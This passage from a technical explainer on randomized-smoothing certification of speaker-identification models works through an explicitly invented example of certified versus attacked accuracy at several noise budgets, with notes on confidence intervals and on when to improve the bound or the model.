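The error probability in step 3 limits the chance of a false certificate for each recording. If it is 0.001, 500 recordings produce at most 0.5 false certificates on average. The confidence interval in step 7 reflects uncertainty from the choice of recordings and speakers. Five recordings from one speaker carry less information than five from different speakers. With five recordings per speaker and a correlation of 0.3 between results for the same speaker, the interval is $\sqrt{1+4\times0.3}\approx1.5$ times as wide as the usual formula for independent recordings gives.

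This invented example uses 500 three-second recordings, five from each of 100 speakers, and a model that averages embeddings at $\sigma=0.01$. The fourth column estimates $A_\infty$ with far more copies and no safety margin, so it carries no guarantee.

| L2 budget | SNR | Certified | Estimated $A_\infty$ | Survive attack, 100 draws per step | Survive attack, 1 draw per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
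| 0 | | 78% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.002 | 75 dB | 55% | 66% | 84% | 91% |
| 0.004 | 69 dB | 21% | 27% | 73% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 61 dB | 0% | 0% | 41% | 87% |
| 0.04 | 49 dB | 0% | 0% | 6% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 35 dB | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38% |

The smoothed model identifies 92% of clean recordings but certifies only 78%. The 14-point gap comes from sampling and abstentions, and the simpler procedure might recover some of it.

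At 0.004, the gap between empirical and certified accuracy appears to be 69 points under the one-draw attack. Better gradients remove 17 of those points, and sampling explains about 6. The remaining 46 could come from a loose bound or an attack that is still too weak. The evaluator should report that true robust accuracy on these recordings lies between 21% and 73%, and omit the one-draw attack's 90% from the summary. Given the correlation above, the 95% intervals are about ±5 points for the certified share and ±6 points for the surviving share.

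The two ends of the table need different improvements. At 0.002, a tighter bound could raise the certified share to as much as 84%, so the proof is worth improving. At 0.04, the attack breaks all but 6% of recordings, so no proof can certify more than 6% for this model, and the network itself would have to become more robust. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* does this for images by training against attacks on the smoothed model, and Korzh and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a possible next step for speaker models.
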